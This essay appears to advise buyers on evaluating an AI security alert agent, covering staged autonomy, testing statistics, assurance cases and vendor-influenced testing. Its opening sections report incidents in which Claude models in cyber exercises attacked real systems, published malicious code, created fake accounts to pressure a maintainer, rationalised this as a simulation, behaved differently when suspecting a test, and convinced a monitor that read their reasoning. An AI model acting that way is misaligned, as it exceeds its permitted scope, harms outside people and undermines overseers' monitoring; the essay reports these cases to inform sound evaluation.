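An AI agent may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test, as METR feared with Claude Opus 4.6. The opposite happened in the incidents of 2026, when Claude models that were supposed to be attacking practice targets broke into real systems. Some of the models treated those systems as part of the exercise.

In the worst of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), accepted this as the likely explanation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from its statements. When researchers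 showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on the original model's conduct until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays of the incident, it accessed the target in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this rate, which fell to 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Two models from the same developer needed different warnings, so a good record for one version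 is weak evidence about the next.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic has since added one, but says nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably represent a model's behaviour in use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept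 it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A buyer therefore can't rely on an agent's answers about what it would do.

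Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The drop among the newer Claude models may partly reflect progress, but it is hard to interpret because those models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

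The models' task in all these exercises was to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The rates are therefore little evidence of how an agent that judges alerts would behave. The more worrying finding for a buyer is that a developer with full access to its own models tested them before release and still missed the problem.

### An update that defeated earlier tests

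A successful record can also mislead. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the company's July 2024 outage to a new type of detection rule introduced that February. The rule's definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

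The new rule type passed a stress test on 5 March, and four updates that used it worked without trouble by late April. On 19 July CrowdStrike released an update that did need the 21st value. An automatic check had also been written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so it approved the update. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took until about 29 July to get nearly all the affected customers' Windows computers back online.

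CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update because of the March test, its trust in the automatic check and the success of four earlier updates. But all four had left the 21st field open, so they only repeated the same success. The alert agent could build the same kind of record by correctly handling 5,000 alerts about stolen passwords, which would reveal almost nothing about how it handles theft by an employee.

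The faulty update contained ordinary rules, so the outage isn't evidence that AI is unpredictable. CrowdStrike was more cautious with its AI models. It tested them inside the company first, then with early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The rules went out more quickly, without those protections. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released rule updates to small groups first, checked the effects, and then widened or reversed the release. Customers can also decide when and where to install them.

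### Earning authority in steps

*Trust, Then Autonomy*, a framework that Bobby Filar presented in May 2026, treats autonomy as something the customer grants based on evidence rather than a feature the vendor sells. It has five levels. At the first, the AI only provides information. At the second, it recommends actions and a person approves each one. At the third, it acts within set limits and people review its actions afterwards. At the fourth, it acts alone in well-tested situations, and at the fifth, it does so across all the situations it understands well. *Trust, Then Autonomy* rates a good second-level product above a poor fourth-level one.

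Filar is head of AI at Sublime Security, which sells AI agents and offers buyers a guide to judging them by this framework. A vendor that defines the scale can easily choose one on which its own products do well. Still, some of the advice could cost Sublime sales, such as starting with human approval and not hurrying. The framework also gives customers useful questions for vendors, including how far the damage from a wrong decision at 3 a.m. could spread and how the customer would undo it. Its larger weakness is that it doesn't specify how many errors should stop a product from moving up the scale or send it back down.

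The company with the alert agent could first replay its past incidents, giving the agent the events as they arrived and comparing its verdicts with what investigators later established. It would have to hide everything written afterwards, because the agent could otherwise score well by finding a ticket marked "confirmed attack" in the logs. It should also prefer incidents that happened after the developer trained the model, because the model may have read about earlier ones. Replay is quick, and the company can repeat it after every update, but it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

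Next, the company would run the agent alongside its existing defences, while a separate program recorded the actions the agent requested without carrying them out. This removes much of the difference between test and use, since the events are real and arrive in their usual mix. Some difference remains, because an agent that asks to isolate a laptop and then sees the laptop still sending traffic may infer that its requests aren't being carried out.

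Analysts would examine cases where the agent and the existing defences disagreed, and a random sample where they agreed. They should reach their own verdict before reading the agent's reasons, because a busy analyst might simply accept them, as one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found that, in the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

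In the third step, the agent's requests would take effect once an analyst approved them. In the fourth, it would act alone, but only on actions that the company can easily reverse, and within limits enforced in code. Disconnecting a laptop is a good candidate, unlike deleting an account, because an analyst can reconnect the laptop in a minute.

The logs may have expired before anyone thinks of reopening a closed alert, so closing one can be harder to reverse than isolating a laptop, even though it looks easier. The company should therefore grant the power to close alerts separately, and probably later than the power to isolate laptops.

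### Promotion and withdrawal

The company should write its conditions before the trial begins. Otherwise managers who have paid for the agent will be tempted to accept whatever results they get. The table gives an example for alerts about stolen passwords, and the company would repeat the steps for each other kind of alert or action. The numbers are illustrative, and the length of each step depends on how much confidence the company wants.

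| Step | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judge old events | Flags at least 19 in 20 known attacks |
| Parallel running | Judge live events and change nothing | Would have isolated at most two healthy laptops a day |
| Approval | Request isolation | Analysts reject fewer than 1 request in 20 and catch most planted errors |
| Acting alone | Isolate laptops, up to five an hour | None: servers need a separate decision |

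The agent should lose autonomy faster than it gains it. If it isolates a forbidden machine, misses an attack of a kind it had seemed to handle well, or suddenly flags far fewer events than usual, it should go back to needing approval that day, and the company can investigate afterwards. The company should also rehearse working without the agent, because analysts who haven't judged a raw event for a year may struggle to take over. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, recommends exercises in which the security tools are wrong, slow or under an attacker's control.

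A new model or new instructions should also send the agent back a step or two. If the vendor changes the model every few weeks, an agent that had to start again each time might never act alone. To avoid this, the company could let the old version keep its authority while the new one runs in parallel. That works only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the contract should require it.

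### What a quiet period proves

The alert agent handles about ten attacks a day, so it will soon have a substantial record on common ones. The attacks that could ruin the company are much rarer. If a skilled intruder gets in once every two years on average, there is about a 78% chance (e^−0.25) that a six-month trial will include no such intrusion, however good or bad the agent is.

Quiet months may even count slightly against the agent. If it catches every skilled intruder, the company has a 78% chance of finding no serious intrusion in six months. If it misses them all, and half the missed intrusions stay hidden until after the trial, the chance rises to about 89%:

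0.78 + (0.22 × 0.5) = 0.89

A manager is slightly more likely to report that "nothing has happened since we installed it" when the agent is useless than when it works.

The company can add to a thin record by staging attacks during the trial without telling the analysts. It can also plant decoys, such as fake passwords that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who tries one is almost certainly an intruder, and the company can check whether the agent had flagged anything beforehand. Decoys catch only intruders who use them, but they can reveal missed intrusions without relying on the agent or the analysts.

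The record also comes from a period when attackers had little reason to study the agent. Once the agent can disconnect computers without human approval, an intruder gains more by learning how to avoid it or how to make it isolate healthy machines. So the company would have to keep staging attacks after giving the agent that authority, using testers who know how it works.

### Approvers who stop looking

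Requiring human approval may not be safe, because people are poor at spotting rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found that people supervising an automated system while doing other work noticed only about a third of its failures when it was consistently reliable, compared with about four fifths when its reliability varied.

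None of these people were security analysts approving an AI agent's requests, and there is little direct evidence about analysts who do, but the setting is similar enough to cause concern. Suppose the agent makes 100 requests a day and 99 are right. If analysts notice a third of the wrong ones, they will approve about two wrong requests every three days. Human approval may therefore be least reliable once the agent is accurate enough that analysts relax.

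Inattention also makes the evidence for promoting the agent unreliable. If tired analysts approve nearly everything, the agent's approval rate will look excellent, and the company may give it more authority. The table's condition about planted errors is meant to prevent this. The company would mix a few deliberately wrong requests with the real ones, block them from taking effect, and count how many the analysts reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If analysts approve half the planted errors, their approvals of the agent's real requests are weak evidence that it deserves more authority.

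Durbin suggests that an AI system should hand over to a person when its confidence falls or the stakes are high, because fewer requests would help analysts pay attention. The second condition is easier to apply, since models like Canale's gave every answer the same confidence score, and a fall in confidence would never trigger a handover.

### The cost of waiting

Attacks continue during every month that the agent spends watching or asking permission while people deliberate. Tracebit, which sells decoys, points to an April test by the AI Security Institute in which AI agents carried out, unattended, a 32-step attack that would have taken a human about 20 hours. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that AI cut the time its engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. That figure is the company's own and measures speed, not accuracy, but it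 suggests how much time a defender could lose by leaving the work to people.

Durbin wants human approval to be the default, while granting that automatic containment can be vital in the first seconds of an attack. The right default depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the loss that immediate action would prevent and C is the cost of acting wrongly, the company gains on average by letting the agent act at once when:

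p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose immediate isolation would save $20,000 in a real attack. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs perhaps $100 of an employee's time, so immediate isolation saves money on average if more than about 0.5% of such alarms are real. Wrongly isolating a server that handles customers' orders might cost $500,000, so more than 96% of those alarms would have to be real.

An agent with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, whose alarms are real 9% of the time, easily meets the threshold for isolating laptops but falls far short of the one for the server. The company could reasonably let it isolate laptops after a short trial, if staff would tolerate about 100 mistaken isolations a day. For the server, the company should keep an analyst on call who can decide within minutes, because even a long and excellent record on laptops wouldn't show that 96% of the server alarms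 were real.

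## How much confidence the evidence can give

The record a company needs depends on how strong a claim it wants to make about the alert agent. A feasible amount of evidence can justify some claims but not others, so the sceptics who hold that it could never justify high trust in such a system are partly right. For most claims, a short calculation shows whether enough evidence could be collected.

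### The number of tests

Suppose the agent misses a share p of attacks. It catches any one attack with probability 1 − p, and it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants an agent with a miss rate of p or worse to have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of attacks the agent must catch without a single miss:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

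The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks caught without a miss | Time at ten real attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 days |
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 years |

These figures are minimums, and a single miss raises the number of attacks required from 299 to 473. An agent whose miss rate is within the limit can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks. At 0.1% the chance is 74%, so a vendor needs a product far better than it claims to be fairly sure of passing.

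The company can stage attacks instead of waiting for real ones. If the agent takes a minute over each, 2,995 attacks take about two days. The hard part is writing 2,995 attacks that differ enough to count separately.

The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would rarely pass the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely the agent was to be good enough before the test.

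### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if the test attacks resemble those in real use, the results are independent of one another, and the agent stays the same.

A reliability figure has a definite meaning only for a stated pattern of use. Suppose the agent catches every attack that uses a stolen password but misses one in five thefts by employees. If such thefts make up 5% of real attacks and the rest use stolen passwords, the agent misses 1% of attacks overall. A test of 299 attacks is meant to give an agent with that miss rate only a 5% chance of catching them all. But testers find employee theft hard to stage, so it makes up only 1% of their test, which raises the agent's chance of catching all 299 to 55%. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a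 model will complete its next n tasks without failure under a stated pattern of use.

Alerts are not independent tests when one intrusion sets off many of them. An agent fooled by a cover story in one alert will probably be fooled by it in the next. If 299 alerts came from ten intrusions, the company may have little more than ten independent tests, and ten successes rule out only miss rates above 26%.

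Changes to the agent also limit the evidence. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the company sees about 300 real attacks before it has to start collecting evidence again, so it could never use real attacks alone to show a miss rate much below 1%.

An attacker does more damage to the calculation than any of these, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent has a miss rate of 0.1%, and an intruder tries 1,000 variants of an attack, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

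1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So an agent could pass 2,995 tests and still have a 63% chance of letting this intruder in. If the agent catches all the variants for the same reason, the chance stays closer to 0.1%. But an intruder who learns from each failure can succeed much more than 63% of the time, as Nasr and colleagues found with adaptive attacks.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

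Decades ago, engineers debated how much confidence evidence could give in the safety of aircraft. A much-quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This isn't excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no earlier opinion could conclude from a perfect record. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

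t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. The estimate grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the remaining ones cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a vendor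 that fixes the alert agent after a miss can't simply add the successes from before the fix to those after it.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered other kinds of evidence. If a vendor's development method has produced n good products out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next one is good at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Mathematical proofs cover a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Adding a good track record to a long test without failures raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the aircraft requirement.

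Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

One remedy is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can establish by testing that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could watch for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was about a thousand times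 more reliable than it was. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that rarely need to respond. They calculated that if a system needs to respond only once a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for a one-in-a-billion requirement. The exception doesn't apply to flight software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. The alert agent faces ten attacks a day, which makes it closer to the once-a-month system, but somebody still has to create each test attack and decide whether the agent judged it correctly.

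Almost 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, found that their basic message still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt now lay in whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the answers could be trusted. They also explained that the highest reliability anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Other writers had often wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim was possible.

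According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, with the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

A miss rate of 5% or 1% is not hard to test, but testing cannot establish a claim such as "the agent will never isolate the payroll server". That claim needs a limit in code and a proof that the limit holds.

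### Right once and right every time

A model that scores high on one attempt at each task may still fail often when it has to repeat the work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in families of four close variants, with details such as names or layouts changed. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times.

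The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 right for only 86% of families on average. Small differences between models grew large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4% of questions right in all 16 runs. If its 2.2% error rate had applied independently to every run, that figure would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It was higher because the errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions they failed every time, and half from questions they sometimes got right. A buyer needs to know which kind of failure the alert agent has. Running it three times and taking the majority verdict would help with attacks it misses only occasionally, but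 not with attacks it always misses.

Using a different company's model as a second opinion may also help less than it seems. In one family of spatial reasoning tests, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed 78 of 108 runs on that variant, but only 11 runs on the other three combined. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so separate development did not prevent a shared weakness, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made overlapping mistakes.

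The exact rates don't transfer to security work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed in their trials, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The alert agent mostly reads text, and the best models were more consistent on text.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found a similar problem with tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Models that scored similarly after a few tries per request could have substantially different failure rates after many. Broadwater treats each run as an independent trial but warns that this may make the estimates look more certain than they are. Running one request 300 times can show how consistently a model handles that request, but it shows very little about how the model handles other requests.

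### Starting from a partial belief

A buyer who has seen an agent pass 299 tests wants to know the probability that its miss rate is below 1%. Bayes' theorem can answer that only if the buyer first says how likely each possible miss rate was before the tests, and hardly anyone can justify such a detailed opinion.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the buyer to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% confident that the miss rate is 0.1% or lower". Many detailed opinions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the agent after the test, and reports that confidence.

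Let θ be the buyer's starting confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, and let b be the limit the buyer cares about. The most pessimistic opinion puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst value that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above b, where an agent is bad enough to break the limit but still has the best possible chance of passing. After n catches and no misses, confidence that the miss rate is within the limit is at least:

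θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

How confident a buyer can be after a test depends heavily on the evidence they had before it. Suppose a buyer starts out 75% confident that a product misses at most 0.1% of attacks. If the product then catches all 299 attacks in a test, the buyer can be about 98% confident that it misses no more than 1%. A buyer who starts with only 10% confidence reaches 62% after the same test. An audit of the vendor's own test records might justify starting at 75%, while 10% might be reasonable in a market where poor products are common and hard to recognise.

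Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that such results are cautious only for a particular claim. The most pessimistic opinion about "the miss rate is below 1%" may not be the most pessimistic about "the agent will miss nothing next month". A company that changes the claim has to redo the calculation. It also has to ask whether the tests were independent, because the formula assumes they were.

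### When the tests may be correlated

Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao built doubt about independence into the method. They used a model with one extra quantity, λ, the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another. If p is the overall failure rate, the chance of n successes in a row is:

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals p, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next test fails, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is larger, failures come in clusters. If an agent misses 1% of attacks and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, it has a 73% chance of catching 299 in a row, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. Its misses come in runs of about ten, so the 299 results provide only as much evidence as about 30 independent ones.

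In the extreme case where one failure guarantees the next, extra tests add no evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate that a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses could then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a perfect test record can eventually reduce confidence. In one example, an assessor begins 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor allows for some chance that the tests are positively correlated, confidence first rises as the successes accumulate, then falls. If the tests were sound, even a good program would probably have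 failed at least once in a very long run, so the assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the tests are too easy or that the program that marks the results overlooks failures.

An assessor can end up more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, because the failures show that the test can detect them. However, each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed afterwards.

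Software that may contain no faults is an exception. If the assessor is 70% confident that a program is perfect and assigns a 5% chance to positive correlation, confidence stays at or above about 93% even after an endless run of successes. This could apply to the gatekeeper program but not to the alert agent's model, since nobody has grounds to think that the model never misses an attack.

The fall in confidence comes from combining the most damaging beliefs that the assessor has not ruled out, so it isn't a prediction that agents with perfect records are bad. It is useful for showing when more tests of the same kind have stopped helping. The company could then check the test itself by running a much weaker agent through the same 299 attacks. If the weak agent also catches them all, the attacks were too easy or the marking was wrong.

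### Trusting a system for a short time

A company rarely has to decide whether to trust the agent for its whole life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve aircraft software after only about a thousand test flights, when a successful type of aircraft may go on to make hundreds of millions. Let q be the chance that the software has no dangerous faults, and f its failure rate per flight if it does have some. The chance of n flights without failure is:

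q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

Careful development and checking can make q high, and q doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows. The test flights have to cover the remaining risk only for the first few months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next few, when more aircraft are flying. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory and proposed to test whether the numbers worked and whether certifiers found it plausible.

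The alert agent's model almost certainly has faults, but the company can shorten the period for which it needs confidence in the agent. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has gone ten months without a serious mistake has a 50% chance of going another ten without one, and a 91% chance (10 ÷ 11) of going one more month. This supports extending the agent's authority in steps and renewing it often, provided that neither the model nor the attackers' behaviour has changed.

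### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

No test, proof or audit covers everything the company needs to know, so an assurance case sets out how they fit together. It starts with a claim, divides it into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support each one, and states the assumptions that link them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance case templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, on behalf of Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. In their scheme, an unsupported claim is an assumption, and the case must label it as one.

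Suppose the company wants to claim that, for the next three months, the alert agent is fit to judge alerts about stolen passwords and to isolate laptops without approval. The results in this table are invented, but the company could obtain results of this kind.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What still rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misses fewer than 5% of these attacks | It caught all 59 that an outside team staged | The staged attacks resemble real ones and differ from each other | The company now has the model that the team tested |
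| It wrongly isolates at most two laptops a day | Results from 30 days of parallel running | The next three months will be like those 30 days | The model has not changed since |
| Staff will notice an attacker's failed attempts in time | A two-week adaptive test and a drill for analysts | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers | Attackers can't buy a copy to practise on |
| The agent never isolates a protected server | A machine-checked proof about the gatekeeper | The list of servers is complete | The agent has no other tool that could cut one off |
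| The company will notice changes in the agent | A nightly replay of 500 old alerts | Any change that matters affects old alerts too | The vendor announces every new model |

The last column is probably the most useful to a buyer, because it turns a general worry about vendor assurance into five checkable statements. The company can check one itself by looking up the agent's account permissions. The statements about the model are harder for it to check, particularly if the vendor rents the model from another company. Although the table gives separate evidence for the first two sub-claims, they would both fail if the vendor had quietly replaced the model.

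Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 77% confident that all five hold (0.95⁵). If it doesn't know how the doubts are related, it can still be at least 75% confident, because the chance that at least one sub-claim fails can't exceed 25%, the sum of the five 5% risks. To be 95% confident in the whole claim without assuming independence, it would need to be 99% confident in each sub-claim.

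Few sub-claims have numbers good enough to treat this way. For example, nobody can say very precisely how likely the server list is to be complete. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence across a case as a research topic, and expect assessors in many situations to work through the doubts until they judge that none is still significant. Two careful assessors could disagree about that judgement, but they can at least use the case to find which line of the table they disagree about.

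### Confirmation bias and listed doubts

Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe. A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was "safe anyway".

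The alert agent's case could easily turn out the same way. Whoever wrote it probably works for the manager who bought the agent, the project is late, and a table looks finished when every cell has an entry.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose writing the doubts into the case. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, such as a stolen-password attack that the agent dismissed last week. An undercutting defeater suggests that the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as one person having written all 59 staged attacks in an afternoon. The case's author must either answer each doubt with further evidence or leave it visible. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is wrong, and they list personal bias as a separate source of doubt.

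To check the result from the 59 attacks, the company could ask someone else to write 20 more without seeing the originals. If the agent catches them all, there is less reason to doubt the 5% figure. If it misses four, the company learns that the figure was wrong before an intruder can take advantage of the error.

This is a good reply to the charge that assurance cases hide bad news, but it only partly answers Leveson. An author who wants the agent approved can list ten weak doubts, answer them all and leave out the strong one. Bloomfield and colleagues tried to guard against this by holding two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. The company could similarly give its draft to the testers who attacked the agent and pay them for each serious doubt the author left out.

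## Whether the checkers are independent

The company with the alert agent can sensibly pay testers for every serious doubt they raise, because it wants to learn of faults before an intruder finds them. But a vendor that pays for a test usually hopes it will find no faults. Formal validation requires a checker other than the seller, but the seller can still influence that checker. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had helped to design the "fully independent" test of its weapons scanners. A buyer who relies on a test that the vendor helped to design is still partly relying on the vendor's word.

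### How a vendor can influence a test

The table shows five things a vendor may control, and how each could improve the alert agent's results.

| What the vendor controls | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Payment | Hire the laboratory that was kindest to its earlier products |
| Access | Give testers a specially tuned copy, or very little time |
| Publication | Keep a bad report private |
| The testing standard | Vote for rules that reveal the attacks beforehand |
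| Participation | Skip any test it expects to do badly in |

None of this requires anyone to falsify a result. Suppose the agent misses 10% of attacks, and the vendor hires five honest laboratories that each stage 20 attacks. The chance that at least one of them records a perfect score is:

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.48

If the vendor may publish one report and bury four, it has almost an even chance of advertising a perfect score.

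### NSS Labs' test of CrowdStrike

In 2016 CrowdStrike hired the laboratory NSS Labs to test its EDR product, Falcon, privately. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike ended the arrangement over the quality of the tests, which had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then got a copy of Falcon through a reseller and tested it for a public report.

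In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop the test laboratory NSS Labs from publishing a report. According to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab*, the judge did not think that NSS Labs had broken its contract or that its results would reveal trade secrets. The judge also thought that, even if the report was wrong, blocking it would hurt NSS Labs more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, because CrowdStrike could respond with its own data.

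NSS Labs published the report, which rated Falcon poorly. In May 2019, as part of a confidential settlement, it retracted the result and apologised. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that nobody had properly switched on Falcon's features for preventing attacks. The wrong result had been public for more than two years. CrowdStrike could dispute it, as the judge had expected, but buyers who couldn't check either account had to decide whether to trust the laboratory or the vendor.

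### The suit against vendors and AMTSO

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and AMTSO, the testing standards body. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS Labs accused the vendors of conspiring to boycott it and of using licence terms that prevented it from legally buying products for public tests. It also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that would have laboratories tell vendors in advance how they planned to test. NSS Labs compared this to handing out the answers before an exam.

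American law treats some agreements between competitors, including certain boycotts, as illegal without proof that they harmed the market. AMTSO claimed an exemption that a 2004 law gives standards bodies. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (June 2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. The exemption requires a balance of interests, and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department pointed out that even requiring 70% of votes does not protect a minority if one group holds overwhelming voting power. It did not argue that AMTSO or the vendors had broken the law.

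That August, the court dismissed the claims, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, but let it file again. WSGR, the law firm that represented Symantec, reports that NSS Labs filed a new complaint in October and withdrew it on 3 December, the day before its reply to the defendants was due. NSS Labs said AMTSO had become fairer in the meantime. AMTSO called the suit disruptive, expensive and without merit. No court decided whether there had been a boycott.

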